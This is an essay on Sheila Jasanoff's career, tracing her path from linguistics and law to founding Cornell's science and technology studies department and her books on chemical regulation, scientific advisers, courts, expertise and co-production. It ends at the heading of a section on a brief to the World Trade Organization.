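# Sheila Jasanoff: her career from law to science and technology studies at Cornell and Harvard

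## From mathematics and law to the Cornell department, 1960–1998

Sheila Jasanoff (born 1944) is a scholar of science, law and public policy, and Pforzheimer Professor of Science and Technology Studies at the Harvard Kennedy School. Her field, science and technology studies (STS), is the study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how these and society shape each other. She worked at Cornell University from 1978 to 1998 and was the founding chair of its STS department, according to *Sheila Jasanoff*, the Holberg Prize's short biography of its 2022 laureate.

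Jasanoff came to science and technology studies (STS) through mathematics, chemistry, linguistics and law, and most of her changes of field had practical causes. In *Fifteen Questions*, an interview for the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, Iqbal asked what had shaped her decision to enter STS, and she replied that "decision" was the wrong word.

### Two names and two origins

The abbreviation STS stands for both "science and technology studies" and "science, technology and society". *ST(&)S* (Pickersgill and Jasanoff, 2018), an interview by the Edinburgh scholar Martyn Pickersgill, traces the two names to opposite sides of the Atlantic.

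"Science, technology and society," as the field was named in America, grew out of public worry. Cutcliffe (2001) recounts that by the mid-1960s American writers had begun to question whether science and technology were purely beneficial, as most people had assumed. They were concerned about the Vietnam War, the nuclear arms race, air and river pollution, and the pesticides that Rachel Carson had written about. Universities responded with teaching programs meant to make students, including future scientists and engineers, think about the uses of their work. Cornell's program dates from 1969 and Stanford's from 1971. These programs dealt mostly with technology and its politics and largely did not examine how scientists arrive at their findings.

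European scholars started from that question. David Edge founded the Science Studies Unit at the University of Edinburgh in 1966, where the philosopher David Bloor developed what he called the "strong programme". Daston (2009), in *Science Studies and the History of Science*, singles out its central rule, the symmetry principle. Under this rule, an analyst may not explain scientists' acceptance of a theory by saying that it was true, and must look for the same kinds of causes behind belief in accepted and rejected theories. In the same period, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar observed a working laboratory much as ethnographers observe a village, and published the result as *Laboratory Life* (1979).

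Lorraine Daston, a historian of science who then directed the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin, saw two impulses here that did not always agree. People on the American side wanted a more rational science policy and more responsible scientists, while the sociologists of scientific knowledge were making a radical critique of science's claim to authority. Jasanoff has insisted on both for much of her career. She told Pickersgill that scholars in the field have to ask what is special about science and technology and also what they mean for the rest of the world. In *The Floating Ampersand*, an essay named for the "and" that changes place when STS is spelled out, Jasanoff (2016) grants that the ambiguity of the double name first helped STS win acceptance among scientists and engineers but may have hurt its long-term standing in research universities.

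### Mathematics, linguistics and law

Jasanoff's family moved from Mumbai to suburban New York when she was a child. She entered Radcliffe College, Harvard's college for women, in 1960, and according to The Harvard Crimson she was more than two years younger than most other freshmen. She concentrated in mathematics, which few Radcliffe students did. Her *Curriculum Vitae* dates her A.B. to 1963, while the Crimson places her in the class of 1964. According to the Harvard Gazette (2022), people commonly saw science in those years as a purely reasoned pursuit, free of the social influences that affect other disciplines.

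Jasanoff's parents chose the scientific track for her. In her autobiographical essay *The Road to STS*, she calls this fairly typical for the child of a highly educated Indian family and adds that her father insisted on doctoral work in chemistry at the University of Bonn. It was a false start for a very young foreign woman working in a new language, at a time when German universities were still recovering from their wartime losses. At Bonn she met her future husband, Jay Jasanoff, who had studied linguistics at Harvard, and she switched to his subject. She told The Harvard Crimson that her father cut her off over the change. She took an M.A. in linguistics at Bonn in 1966 and returned to Harvard for a doctorate.

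Noam Chomsky and his colleagues at MIT were then remaking linguistics with the theory of generative grammar. Jasanoff preferred the older specialty of historical linguistics, which offered concrete problems whose solutions one could hope to demonstrate. Her dissertation explained the origin of a set of Bengali verb endings. Bengali builds certain past tenses on participles and adds personal endings, which show who is acting. These endings do not occur in Oriya and Assamese, Bengali's two closest eastern relatives. She received her PhD in 1973.

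Sheila Jasanoff's training in linguistics did not lead to a job. Indian languages were marginal in American universities, and nobody was hiring a historical linguist of Bengali. Jay Jasanoff was by then an assistant professor at Harvard, and two people in the same small specialty were unlikely to both find good posts in one town. So in 1973 she entered Harvard Law School, thinking of law as a trade. She told Pickersgill that the family thought it couldn't hurt. She defended her linguistics dissertation three weeks after her law classes began.

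By the time she received her JD in 1976, she knew that she did not want to practice corporate law. One of her professors helped her get a job at Bracken, Selig and Baram, a Boston environmental firm where she joined three partners as the fourth lawyer. Congress was passing a major environmental law about every other year, and Jasanoff remembers the agencies that had to apply these laws as overwhelmed. The firm worked for state and federal agencies and for citizens' groups that were using the new statutes to block developments. She practiced for only two years, but she saw regulation from both sides while its rules were still unsettled, and regulation became the subject of her first books.

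The two-career problem returned in 1978, when Jay Jasanoff's path to tenure led to Cornell, in Ithaca, New York. The town had about 30,000 people and almost no work for an environmental lawyer.

### A half-time post at Cornell

Cornell's Program on Science, Technology and Society was nine years old when Jasanoff arrived. Three scientists and a philosopher had founded it, and she names the chemist Franklin Long as its chief architect. McLafferty, Carpenter and Meinwald (2001) independently support her account of Long's role in *Franklin Asbury Long*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, which reports that he became the new program's director in 1969 and held the post for four years. Long had advised three presidents on science and taken part in the 1963 test-ban negotiations in the Soviet Union. In 1969 the Nixon White House cancelled his appointment as head of the National Science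 Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, because he had criticized antiballistic missiles. The Cornell Alumni Magazine gives some of the credit for the program to the university's president, Dale Corson, who encouraged such ventures before "multidisciplinary" was a fashionable word.

The program at first had no standing among social scientists. Dorothy Nelkin (1933–2003) changed that after the founders hired her to study problems they had little time for themselves. Nelkin had a bachelor's degree from Cornell and, according to NYU School of Law's *In Memoriam*, never earned an advanced degree. Her first book, published in 1971, was about a plan to build a nuclear power plant on Cayuga Lake, near Ithaca. Her 1979 collection *Controversy* had chapters on nuclear waste, air bags, vinyl chloride in the workplace, fetal research and the teaching of creation in schools. The contributors studied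 public disputes by following the parties involved. They repeatedly found that people in different social positions interpreted the same observations differently, and that the more powerful side's interpretation usually prevailed.

When the Society for Social Studies of Science gave Nelkin its Bernal Prize in 1988, the philosopher Ronald Giere credited her with inventing controversy studies. Jasanoff (2012), in *Genealogies of STS*, finds Nelkin's books largely without social theory and close to the surface of events. Yet she also argues that scholars who trace STS back to Thomas Kuhn and Bruno Latour leave out Nelkin's broader view of controversy. Latour studied controversies mainly in laboratories and journals, whereas Nelkin studied them among courts, agencies, companies and protesters, where people also fight over values and money. Jasanoff's own research has continued to focus on these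 settings.

A partner in the Boston firm knew Nelkin from her work on the anti-nuclear movement and introduced Jasanoff to her. Jasanoff visited the program in the spring of 1978. It had enough left of its founding grant for a half-time postdoctoral fellowship, but she needed a research plan and had never written one. Someone at Harvard suggested the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the newest of the major environmental laws, which gave the federal government authority over industrial chemicals. She proposed to study how officials were implementing it.

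Meanwhile, three young researchers in the program, all living on temporary grants, had asked the NSF to fund a comparison of chemical regulation in France, Britain and the United States. The NSF liked the idea but sent the proposal back, asking the team to add legal expertise and to include Germany, which meant finding someone who could read German. Jasanoff had a Harvard law degree and had studied in Bonn. She spent part of her first year helping to rewrite the proposal, and she told Pickersgill that this set off her entire later career.

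Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists the NSF grant of 1979–81 as a study of Britain, France and the United States, and a second grant for the same years, from the Volkswagen Foundation, for West Germany and the United States. German money therefore seems to have paid at least partly for Germany's inclusion in the project. The project led to *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), a comparison of European and American regulation that she wrote with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen.

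### How the program became a department

Jasanoff held research posts for her first six years and became an associate professor in the program in 1984. This was unusual, because programs at American universities generally borrow their teachers from departments, which hold the permanent positions and propose people for tenure. Jasanoff belonged to no department, but she told Pickersgill that the university had discovered it could grant tenure without one. In 1987 Cornell gave her tenure in its College of Arts and Sciences through a review set up for the purpose.

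In 1988 she became director of the program. The directorship had its own endowment, so she asked to hire someone for the position she was leaving, and Cornell agreed. Within about two years, by what she calls "various ad hoc means", the program had three senior professors and one junior professor who had no other academic home.

One of the senior people was Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist of science. He had a first degree in physics and a doctorate in sociology from Bath, one of the centers of the European approach, and moved from the University of York to Cornell in 1990, according to an obituary from the Bangs Funeral Home. Jasanoff has given two accounts of his appointment. In the 2018 interview, she said it was "pretty much" her own choice, since nobody else was there to tell her what to do, and that she made it to bring the American and European traditions together. In the 2016 essay,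 she describes a 1989 search in which the chair of Cornell's Sociology Department took part. That search failed, Sociology withdrew, and a second search produced Pinch, but Sociology would not at first give him a joint appointment. The accounts are compatible if she chose Pinch and a committee went along, but the 2016 account shows how little Sociology wanted the newcomer.

An NSF grant settled the matter. The agency announced a competition for large grants to train graduate students in STS, and Jasanoff assembled about a dozen faculty members and applied. Six months later the NSF officer in charge called to say that Cornell had lost, but that the head of the biological sciences division had agreed to fund one more grant and Cornell should try again. The second application, on the social implications of changing knowledge in the life sciences, won about $1 million in 1991. By Jasanoff's count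 it was one of only three grants of that size, with the others going to the University of California San Diego and the University of Minnesota. She recalls that the NSF officer had Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit in mind as the model.

Cornell had already begun to discuss what to do with the program, which was housed in the provost's office but had professors of its own. With the grant secured and a physicist, Geoffrey Chester, as dean, the College of Arts and Sciences voted in 1991 to turn the program into a Department of Science and Technology Studies. The new department also took in Cornell's program in the history and philosophy of science and technology.

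Jasanoff remembers about 14 full-time positions, six of them wholly in the department and the rest shared with others, filled by people from about eight fields. She lists a civil engineer, an economist, three philosophers, three or four historians, a biologist, a sociologist and herself, the lawyer. That makes eleven or twelve people, so the total may be slightly off. Some of the historians and philosophers did not want to join anything that sounded like the politically minded STS of the 1970s. The department therefore called itself "science and technology studies", abbreviated S&TS, and its logo set the letters STS over a large gray ampersand. Jasanoff says the compromise rested on a tacit admission that the members shared a subject but not a method.

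Almost all of this comes from Jasanoff, who was recalling it at least 25 years later. Her accounts agree in outline, and her colleagues' recollections fit them but credit more people. *Celebrating TrevorFest* (Domingues, Lorenz and Kagliwal, 2023), a report on a gathering at Cornell in Pinch's memory, calls Pinch instrumental in setting the department's standard. It also calls the department "one of the first" in STS in the United States, which is more careful than Jasanoff's remark to Pickersgill that nothing like it had existed before or since. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, also in upstate New York, had accredited bachelor's and master's degrees in STS by 1977 and began a doctoral program in 1988, according to STS Infrastructures, an online collection on the field. Cornell was unusual in that its program acquired tenured professors before there was a department.

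Jasanoff chaired the department until 1998. She and her colleagues had to write a core curriculum for doctoral students who might arrive from biology, engineering or history, and no settled model existed for it.

### The 1995 *Handbook*

While the department was forming, Jasanoff was also editing the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies* (1995) for the Society for Social Studies of Science. Her co-editors were Pinch and two American sociologists, Gerald Markle and James Petersen. People often call it the field's second handbook, but Jasanoff considers it the first serious one because its predecessor did not cover all of STS. She meant it to serve both sides of the Atlantic, and British authors wrote several of the main chapters, among them Brian Wynne on the public understanding of science and Steve Yearley on the environment. She concedes that continental Europe had a smaller share.

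The book's editors invited proposals openly, and most of the proposals were constructivist, meaning they treated accepted facts as something scientists achieve through work and negotiation. Sociologists of an older American school, who had studied knowledge in other ways, were outnumbered and, as Jasanoff puts it, never quite forgave the upstart field. Historians were also scarce, and Jasanoff complained of their absence in a 1999 address to a joint meeting of the STS and history of science societies. The published version, *Reconstructing the Past, Constructing the Present*, describes an unequal relationship in which STS scholars regard historical research as crucial, while many historians regard STS as incompatible with the faithful reconstruction of the past.

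### Whether STS should be a field of its own

These quarrels bear on the objection, which Jasanoff has had to answer throughout her career, that a university has no reason to pay for a separate STS department if the older disciplines have absorbed its subject. On this view, STS did a service by drawing attention to science and technology when scholars neglected them, but anthropologists now study laboratories and clinics, historians write about earlier ones, and philosophers have taken up the new ideas.

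In her reply to Pickersgill, she argues that disciplines hire people who work on what they regard as their core, such as culture in anthropology or social organization in sociology, so those who study knowledge remain at the edge. She adds that a computer science student who would never sign up for a history of western civilization might well take a course on the social side of computing, and would learn more from it than from scraps of several disciplines. She also holds that STS now has theories of its own. Her main example is co-production, the idea that people make their knowledge of the world and their ways of organizing society together, so that neither simply causes the other. She admits that she may be in a minority on this question even within STS.

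Cornell's experience only partly supports her argument about hiring. The Sociology Department turned Pinch away but offered a joint appointment many years later, and Jasanoff herself notes that graduates of the Cornell department have found posts in leading American sociology departments. Her argument from theory is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how other departments behave, but it leaves open whether co-production needs a department to survive.

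Daston, by contrast, argued that the history of science had become a real discipline since the 1990s because its practitioners had trained as historians and adopted historians' standards of evidence. Science studies still borrowed its methods and remained interdisciplinary, and some of its own members called it undisciplined. She also thought that it treated "science" as a ready-made object, whereas historians had to explain how that object came to exist. Her argument did not depend on institutions, since she guessed that science studies had at least as many university positions and journals as the history of science. Her objection is therefore awkward for someone who builds departments, because it implies that a department alone does not make a discipline.

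Jasanoff and Peter Dear, a historian of science, responded in *Dismantling Boundaries in Science and Technology Studies* (Dear and Jasanoff, 2010). They define a discipline as a training ground for asking particular kinds of questions with particular clusters of methods. By that definition, they argue, the history of science and STS overlap heavily, and leading scholars move easily between them. Their example is regulatory science, the research and review done to meet the needs of a regulator or a law. Scholars can use the same tools to study it in the past and in the present.

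A historian who commented on *The Science (Studies) Wars* (2011), a blog post about the exchange, was only partly persuaded. The commenter agreed that most fields do not divide their subject by date, but said that history keeps one firm line, between the past and everything after it. Friends who had trained as historians and moved to STS programs now asked more general questions about how science is practiced today, and sometimes wanted to reform it. Other historians would usually have considered that out of place. Jasanoff would hardly deny the difference, since she wants STS to matter to public affairs. She has also said that it often fails to. In *Coming of Age in Science and Technology Studies*, she wrote that the field first had to restore its credibility among scientists, deal with its internal fragmentation and become relevant to public life again.

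## Her books on regulation, science advisers and courts, 1985–1995

Between 1985 and 1995, Jasanoff published three books about institutions where scientific findings have to support public decisions: regulatory agencies, their advisory committees and the courts.

### How four countries controlled chemicals

*Controlling Chemicals* (Brickman, Jasanoff and Ilgen, 1985) compares how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated toxic substances. It came from the project that had drawn Jasanoff into comparative research. All four governments had to act on incomplete evidence, under opposing pressure from industry and from unions and safety campaigners. Yet experts regularly fought in public over American decisions and seldom over European ones.

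Ronald Brickman had offered an explanation the year before in *Science and the Politics of Toxic Chemical Regulation*. He argued that officials need some source of authority when they decide a contested matter. They can rely on their rank, bring the affected parties into the decision, or appeal to science. In his account, American regulators could make little use of the first two because Congress, the courts and the White House budget office could all reopen their decisions. They therefore relied on science, hired technical specialists and documented their rules at great length. But the same openness let any company or campaign group attack that science at hearings, in court or in the press.

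Chemicals that might cause cancer were the leading example in the late 1970s. Jasanoff (2005) recalls in *Judgment Under Siege* that American agencies filled the gaps in the evidence with cautious assumptions. They assumed that no dose was safe, that risk fell in proportion to the dose, and that humans were as sensitive as the most sensitive test animal. Manufacturers called these assumptions scientifically untenable and demanded that impartial experts review them.

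European regulators faced the same gaps, but they worked mainly through standing committees of academics, officials and representatives of the affected interests. The maker of a pesticide or food additive supplied test data in a standard form, officials checked the data against their guidelines, and a committee made a recommendation. On France's Ecotoxicity Evaluation Committee, a rapporteur wrote a report for the next full meeting, and the procedure took a few months, while the American equivalent took years. Members of these European committees knew that their influence depended on the committee continuing to function, so they had reason to play down scientific uncertainty and compromise.

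Brickman did not conclude that Europe managed better, because the American system produced more information and made it harder for anyone to gain power by monopolizing knowledge. The European system limited conflict, but the public could not tell how much of a decision was science and how much was bargaining.

Part of the contrast no longer holds. Beinisch's *Book review* (2012) of *The Politics of Precaution*, a later comparison by the political scientist David Vogel, reports that American health and environmental rules were stricter than Europe's from 1960 to 1990 and that Europe's have been stricter since. The argument about procedure has held up better. As late as 2005, Jasanoff wrote that no other country fought political battles over how to review regulatory science. Her comparisons also led her to the idea of civic epistemology, the established ways a country's public tests claims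 to knowledge.

### Science advisers at American agencies

*The Fifth Branch* (1990) is Jasanoff's study of the outside scientists who advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If American regulators depend on science that their opponents can always attack, the support of these advisers matters a great deal. The title refers to them as an additional branch of government. Jasanoff wanted to know why their advice sometimes calmed a controversy and sometimes made it worse.

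In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) distinguishes regulatory science from university research. University researchers publish papers to win recognition from their peers, and when the evidence is poor they can wait for more. People who do regulatory science produce studies and data analyses, often unpublished, to satisfy a legal requirement. They work to statutory deadlines and answer to Congress, the courts and the press. Their studies often span several disciplines, so toxicologists and epidemiologists may disagree in good faith about what counts as a properly controlled experiment. Jasanoff adds that these are ideal types and that real science seldom fits neatly into either.

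Because the standards are so open to dispute, people compete over who may apply them. Jasanoff uses the term "boundary work" for the effort to mark some questions as science and others as policy, which decides who has authority over them. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, a summary on her website, she argues that advisers and officials create this boundary in the process of giving advice, rather than finding it already in place.

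The EPA's ozone standard shows boundary work in practice. In the late 1970s the agency's advisory panel found fault with the science behind a proposed limit. The EPA turned to a second, more sympathetic committee and argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a matter of policy, on which its scientific advisers had no say. This led to a lawsuit and criticism from scientists. In the next review the agency let its advisers discuss that question, met them at least twice, and won their support for a disputed method of assessing risk. Jasanoff credits the change of approach for their support but acknowledges that the EPA had also improved the method. The case therefore cannot show how much the discussions achieved by themselves.

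### The dispute over Alar

*The Fifth Branch* discusses Alar, the trade name of a chemical called daminozide that growers used on apples to regulate their growth, in a chapter called "Advisers as Adversaries". The EPA's pesticide office reviewed animal studies of Alar and one of its breakdown products, and concluded that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market promptly.

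The agency then had to put its case to its Scientific Advisory Panel, whose members acted much like judges. They found all the animal studies flawed and unfit for calculating risk. The EPA felt it could no longer act immediately and asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests. Environmental groups sued, arguing that the agency already had enough evidence, but in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled against them because they had not raised their claims with the agency in time.

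Uniroyal's tests apparently confirmed the earlier findings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, also produced an alarming assessment, based partly on studies that the panel discredited. Consumers grew worried, and their pressure led Uniroyal to withdraw Alar before the EPA had banned it.

Jasanoff accepts that the panel kept the EPA from relying on problematic studies, so a defender could say that it did its job and a public scare overrode it. But its courtroom manner fed suspicions that it was allied with industry, and the public came to trust the campaigners more. The panel had also left open how much evidence is enough to act on. Someone can almost always ask for another study, but people remain exposed while regulators wait for it. Deciding when to act involves values, so regulators cannot settle it through better science alone.

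The FDA had a similar experience with the sweetener aspartame. It set up a board of three scientists to hear the scientific evidence separately from the policy decision. The board wanted more tests on whether aspartame caused brain tumors, but the FDA approved the sweetener for some uses without waiting for them.

Jasanoff was also wary of opening the committees to everyone with a stake. Scientists had rejected a proposal to give industry and environmental groups seats on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, and she saw good reason for caution. An American expert committee exists chiefly to certify that the science behind a decision is legitimate, and interest-group delegates would weaken that assurance. She preferred committees of scientists with varied outlooks who listen to others. Her best example is a panel that advised the FDA on sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes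 fatal allergic reactions. The panel first favored warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, food companies and researchers, it recommended banning sulfites in some foods, including fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA agreed and met no serious opposition, but the scientific question was narrower than the one about Alar.

Such a committee can produce what Jasanoff calls serviceable truth. *Serviceable Truths* (Jasanoff, 2015) repeats the definition from her 1990 book. The knowledge must pass scientific tests, support a reasoned decision, and assure people exposed to the risk that nobody has sacrificed their interests to "an impossible scientific certainty." She sets a higher standard in the later *Back from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where she describes serviceable truths as having "enough buy-in from both science and society" to serve as a basis for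 decisions. By that standard, a sound and fair finding could fail because people refused to accept it.

Jasanoff holds that nobody can cleanly separate science from policy, yet she wants scientists, for symbolic reasons, to keep a separate institutional role. An advisory committee would then draw some of its authority from a view of science that she considers false.

The White House budget office later used only the part of her work that suited it. In August 2003 it proposed to supervise formal outside review of the science behind major regulations, which would have affected an estimated 200 or more draft documents a year. Jasanoff usually stayed out of current controversies, but she spoke against the plan at a National Academy of Sciences workshop and wrote to the office urging it to withdraw the proposal. She objected that regulatory science differs from research and that officials could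 not simply transfer peer review from research to regulation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science referred to her conclusions in a resolution against the plan. The revised proposal of April 2004 dropped some of the most criticized provisions and cited her only for the points that peer review takes many forms and that fair, rigorous review can build consensus.

### Courts and the *Daubert* ruling

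The appeals court in the Alar case avoided the scientific dispute, but judges often cannot. In *Science at the Bar* (1995), Jasanoff argues that courts receive knowledge about science and technology from experts and also help to make it. Its chapters cover injuries from toxic products, genetic engineering and family law.

Disputes over parentage illustrate part of the argument. In 1946 a California court refused to release Charlie Chaplin from supporting a child, although blood tests had shown that he was not the father. In *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993), California's highest court chose a child's genetic mother over the surrogate who had carried it. As Jasanoff reads the decision, the "natural" mother in California may now be someone other than the woman who gave birth. These cases are better evidence that judges define legal categories than that they influence what biologists find.

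Forensic science fits her stronger claim more closely. Legal rules can govern analysts' training and test protocols, and lawyers, judges and jurors then determine whether a reported DNA match is accepted as fact.

Jasanoff's main dispute with the courts concerns *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit by two families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. Since *Frye v. United States* (1923), many courts had admitted scientific evidence if scientists in the field generally accepted it. The Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced this test. Trial judges now had to decide whether expert testimony was reliable and relevant before a jury could hear it. The Court suggested that they ask whether the theory was testable, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method produced errors, and how widely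 experts accepted it.

Jasanoff thinks the *Frye* test had weaknesses because courts had to decide which community counted and who belonged to it. But she finds the new emphasis on falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific claim be open to disproof, far removed from how laboratories work. She also objects that the ruling took part of the fact-finding away from juries and made cases harder for injured people to win. She cites a 2001 study by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill, who found that challenges to expert evidence increasingly ended in summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and that nearly 90 percent of those rulings went against plaintiffs. The figure supports her concern about access to trial but does not show that the rulings were unjust, because some of the excluded testimony may have been poor.

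Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute had popularized the complaint that courts were admitting "junk science". In a later book on *Daubert*, he and Kenneth Foster tried to reconcile workable rules of evidence with scientists' own views of validity. Jasanoff instead asks how far courts should defer to scientists when the purpose of a case is justice.

The lawyer George Annas, reviewing *Science at the Bar* in *Nature*, called it "perceptive and elegantly written". Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, was much harsher about a later book, and his objection also applies to her earlier ones. He complains of her "baroque sentences" and finds it ironic that she questions experts' authority as serving other interests while leaving her own assertions unjustified. Jasanoff partly anticipated this in 1993, when she wrote that one need not accept a rigid or radical constructivism to see that regulatory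 science is especially open to different interpretations. Her case histories rest on documents that others can check, so Sudall's objection applies more to her general theory than to her account of Alar.

### Who counts as an expert

Collins and Evans (2002) raised a different challenge from within STS. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they argued that the field had shown why certified scientists should not monopolize technical decisions but had never worked out how far participation should extend, a question they called the Problem of Extension.

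Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, divided the field's history into waves. Scholars in the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, took scientists' authority for granted. Scholars in the second showed that observation and experiment alone do not settle scientific disputes. Collins and Evans thought this left second-wave scholars with no way to tell experts from anyone else, except by looking back at who had won. Hindsight comes too late for politicians, who have to decide before scientists agree.

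The third wave was to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through experience. Collins and Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it competently with its practitioners. Their main example was Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the Chernobyl fallout. The farmers knew things about their sheep and land that government scientists did not. Other scholars called such people "lay experts", but Collins and Evans called them experts without certificates and stressed that they form small specialist groups. The theory could therefore justify more public involvement in one case and less in another. Collins and Evans conceded that too little participation was still the more pressing practical problem.

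Jasanoff replied in the same journal with *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that analysts cannot identify expertise apart from the institutions and political cultures in which people acquire and use it. She also argued that citizens who take part not only add missing know-how but also question how officials have framed a problem and hold experts to account. Her 2005 chapter supports the first point by comparing three countries. Britain looks for individuals with a record of public service, Germany for committees that represent every relevant viewpoint, and the United States for professional standing.

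Collins and Evans had explicitly separated expertise from political rights, so they could accept that citizens may question experts and still ask whose technical judgment deserves weight. Their approach is of limited use in the Alar case, where the panel's members were plainly experts and the dispute was over whether the evidence justified acting. But Jasanoff's approach gives little help to an official who must soon appoint a committee. In 1993 she advised choosing scientists with a range of views, and admitted that this depended on the experience and integrity of the agency's staff.

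Collins and Evans later said they were criticizing the belief that policymakers could solve these problems by reducing scientists' influence and giving citizens more rights. In *The Fifth Branch*, Jasanoff wanted committees to keep their scientific standing, so this criticism does not apply to the book.

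## Her books on science and political order, 2004–2019

Jasanoff's earlier books were about particular agencies, committees and courts. From 2004 she asked how a society's knowledge and political order come to fit each other, and she developed three concepts to answer this: co-production, civic epistemology and the sociotechnical imaginary.

### Co-production and the African elephant

*States of Knowledge* (Jasanoff, 2004) is a collection of essays that grew out of a graduate seminar she started at Cornell and a workshop at Harvard in 1998. Her opening chapters set out co-production, the idea that how people know the world is inseparable from how they choose to live in it. She was arguing against two simpler views: that science mirrors nature and society adapts to what it finds, and that scientific findings merely express social and political interests. Jasanoff thinks each view leaves out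 half the process, because societies need knowledge to function and knowledge cannot exist without social support.

Many people use "co-production" to mean research that scientists and stakeholders carry out together. In the Future Earth interview *‘To be inclusive, you need more voices’*, Jasanoff explains that her version is more about what things are and how they ought to be.

Jasanoff tells researchers to examine identities, institutions, discourses and representations together. Identities are the roles people hold and the groups they belong to, such as expert, patient or European. Institutions, such as courts and laboratories, certify new knowledge and preserve what a society has already settled. Discourses are the languages people devise or adapt to talk about something new. Representations are the counts, images and models that stand for a thing, and she wants scholars to study their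 politics as well as their accuracy. In her interview with Pickersgill, she says that followers of Michel Foucault might look only at discourse and followers of Bruno Latour only at representation, and that many scholars in her field neglect institutions.

Charis Thompson's chapter on the African elephant illustrates all four. The main institution is CITES, a 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, which bans commercial trade in species on its Appendix I and permits regulated trade in species on Appendix II. In 1977 Iain Douglas-Hamilton, who worked in East Africa, sent questionnaires about elephant numbers to wardens and scientists across the continent. The replies ranged from careful counts to guesses, and he concluded that elephants were in danger across vast areas. Ian Parker, who favored the southern African policy of using elephants commercially to pay for their conservation,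 attacked the survey as bad science. He argued that over 90 percent of the populations either could withstand the current level of killing or were of unknown status.

Better data then contradicted Parker. Aerial counts, rising ivory prices and the falling weight of poached tusks all pointed to decline, and in 1989 the convention's members voted 76 to 11 to put the whole species on Appendix I. Several southern African countries, which considered their own herds well managed, formally opted out. They then argued that the convention should treat Africa's elephants as separate populations, since only some could withstand hunting.

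In 1997 delegations from the 37 countries with elephants met before the convention's conference in Zimbabwe. They agreed on conditions for reopening the ivory trade, including independent monitoring and a 21-month delay. The conference approved the conditions in a secret ballot, then moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II.

By then elephants were represented as several populations in different states of health, no longer as one endangered species. Delegates once divided between East and southern Africa had found a common African identity. Their discourse now included fairness between rich and poor countries as well as extinction, and the convention had new rules and would soon have a global database of ivory seizures. Thompson argues persuasively that better counting alone could not have ended the dispute, because the parties also disagreed about which elephants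 to count together. But one case study cannot show how often the four elements change together. Jasanoff advises scholars to look for co-production at moments of controversy and upheaval, when such changes are easiest to find.

Jasanoff calls co-production an "idiom", a way of interpreting complex events, and does not claim that it is a theory with predictive power. She writes that it "begs for illustration rather than proof." That makes it hard to refute, since a case that did not fit would only be a poor illustration. Sudall's complaint about unjustified assertions is strongest here. Jasanoff's best defense is that the approach leads scholars to evidence that others overlook, and the elephant chapter supports this.

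### How countries judged biotechnology

*Designs on Nature* (2005) compares the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain, Germany and the European Union. *Co-production*, a summary on Jasanoff's website, describes the book as an extended case study of co-production. The book introduced the concept of civic epistemology, which Jasanoff defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways a public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge in its decisions.

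Genetically modified (GM) crops show the differences well. In a companion article, *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005), she explains that a 1986 White House policy placed American biotechnology under existing laws. Officials treated genetic modification as an extension of older breeding methods and assessed only the products. By 2000 the United States grew about two-thirds of the world's GM crops.

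Britain began similarly, though its experts were more cautious about the environment. Then in 1996 the public learned that government advisers had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not pass to humans, and had concealed their doubts. Shoppers turned against GM food. The government set up a more broadly based advisory commission and held a national debate called *GM Nation?*, after which it approved one type of maize and rejected two other crops.

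In 2004 Germany passed a strict law that limited the land available for GM crops, set up a national register and made growers pay neighbors whose fields they contaminated. The European Union's 1990 directives regulated the process of genetic modification itself, but the EU later moved partly toward the American focus on products.

Jasanoff connects these choices to national habits of public reasoning, which she describes further in *Epistemic Subsidiarity* (Jasanoff, 2013). Americans expect opposing parties to fight over the evidence until "sound science" emerges. Germans expect the major interests to negotiate, and they expect an argument that anyone can retrace. In Britain, expert bodies settle doubtful cases one at a time, so a failure by trusted experts was especially damaging.

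She rejects two other explanations for European resistance. Protectionism does not explain it, because European governments often supported GM imports and met resistance from their own publics. Ignorance does not explain it either, because surveys found that most Americans did not know how common GM ingredients were in their food. But the survey finding also weakens her own account, because people who do not know what they are eating have not shown that they trust how their government approved it.

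Reviewers broadly accepted the comparison. Princeton University Press, the book's publisher, quotes Mark Cantley's judgment in *Nature* that the countries' responses reflected "long-standing differences in their political cultures." "Regulatory diversity," a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also noted that policymakers in every jurisdiction had tried to use the authority of science to justify their own political choices.

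Some cases are hard to explain by national style. Jasanoff finds that the United States generally favors innovation and lets the courts deal with complaints afterward. Yet in 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines, while Britain allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old. Jasanoff attributes Bush's policy to his need to keep anti-abortion voters in his coalition. That is plausible, but it means she turns to party politics when the cultural explanation fails.

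Civic epistemology also has difficulty explaining change over time. A stable culture cannot by itself explain the reversal that David Vogel described, in which Europe's rules became stricter than America's. Jasanoff can reply that civic epistemology describes how a country reasons, not how strict its rules will be. Vogel's evidence then does not contradict the idea, but the idea cannot be used to predict whether a country will accept a new technology.

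### The brief to the World Trade Organization

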